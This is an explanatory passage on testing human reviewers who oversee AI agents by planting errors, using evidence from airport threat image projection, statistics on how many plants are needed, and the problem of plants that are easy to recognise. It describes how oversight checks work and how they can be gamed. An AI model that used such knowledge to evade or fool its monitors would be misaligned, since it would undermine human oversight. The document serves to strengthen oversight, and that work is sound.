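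Finally, watching may not reveal the error. A driver who looks at a stationary lorry can see it, even if she expects the car to brake, but a programmer who looks at a silent defect may see only code that runs and passes its checks. To find the defect, she has to compare the code with the requirements or write her own test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the effectiveness of oversight as depending on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability and the available interventions. An assessor should therefore first find out whether a rested expert could catch the error with the information the reviewer receives, because if not, checking the reviewer's attention will not help.

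### Planting errors to test reviewers

Since the usual signs are weak evidence of oversight, an employer can test it directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Many airports already do this with threat image projection software, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it.

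Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports show screening officers planted images of threats because real threats are very rare. Without the planted images, officers would get almost no feedback, and people miss more of the things they seldom encounter. At many airports, EU rules require officers whose hit rate falls below the minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats on average.

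A planted error tests several of the conditions for effective oversight at once, because a reviewer who catches it must have understood the problem, kept her attention on the task and wanted to act. It tests causal power only if the employer also checks that her refusal stops the system. Feedback may also help reviewers improve. After the programmers saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase.

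A planted error must do no harm if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text that the tester saw. The employer must also count how often the reviewer rejects correct work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 3 of 5 planted errors. Her score is 60%, but five errors are too few to estimate precisely what share she would catch in the long run. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with her result.

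| Planted errors caught | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | About 15% to 95% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | About 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | About 50% to 70% |

A reviewer who normally catches only 15% of errors would catch three or more out of five planted errors about one time in 40. One who normally catches 95% would catch three or fewer about equally often. Catching three out of five is therefore compatible with being either a very poor reviewer or an excellent one. If a reviewer caught the same share of 100 planted errors, the employer could conclude that she probably catches at least half.

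If a reviewer checks 200 items a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, collecting 100 results takes 50 working days. Her skill may change in those ten weeks, and the average would hide any decline towards the end of each shift. Planting an error in one of every 20 items would cut the time to ten days, but she would spend more of her effort on planted errors and might come to expect errors more often than they occur in real work.

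Combining results from ten reviewers would give 100 plants in five days, but the total could hide a serious problem with one reviewer. If nine reviewers caught 60 of their 90 plants and the tenth caught none of her ten, the group would still score 60%. Her ten plants are enough to cause concern, since a result of 0 out of 10 makes a long-run catch rate above about 31% unlikely.

These intervals also hold only if the planted errors resemble the errors that matter. If all 100 are deleted files, a score of 60% is weak evidence about whether she would notice a leaked password.

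### Reviewers who learn to spot the plants

Drivers can learn to satisfy a steering-wheel sensor without watching the road, and reviewers may similarly learn to recognize planted errors without looking for real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport security officers rate how realistic 600 images containing planted threats looked. The officers judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would find it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags and other baggage.

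This can inflate a reviewer's score. Suppose 34 of 100 planted threats have flaws that reveal them as tests, and she catches all 34. If she catches 60 in total, she has caught only 26 of the other 66, or 39%. She might also start looking for the flaws instead of the threats, which would make her worse at finding real threats.

The officers in the study may have noticed more flaws than they would at work, because they had just been introduced to the flaws for an hour and could ask the software to mark the planted object. When asked whether an image looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14% of the images. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the planted images still serve their purpose but should be more realistic.

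Plants for AI reviewers could also stand out because a planted command has nothing to do with the agent's task or is more dramatic than the agent's usual mistakes. Employers could make plants more realistic by copying errors that agents have made. Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. But reviewers will get used to familiar errors too, and employers can't plant kinds of errors that nobody has discovered.

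After revealing each planted error, the employer can ask the reviewer whether she had recognized it as planted, and exclude any she did recognize from her score. A second reviewer can also recheck a random sample of the real work she checked. If she catches 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real errors in that sample, the planted errors are too easy, and the employer should not give the AI system more freedom based on her score.
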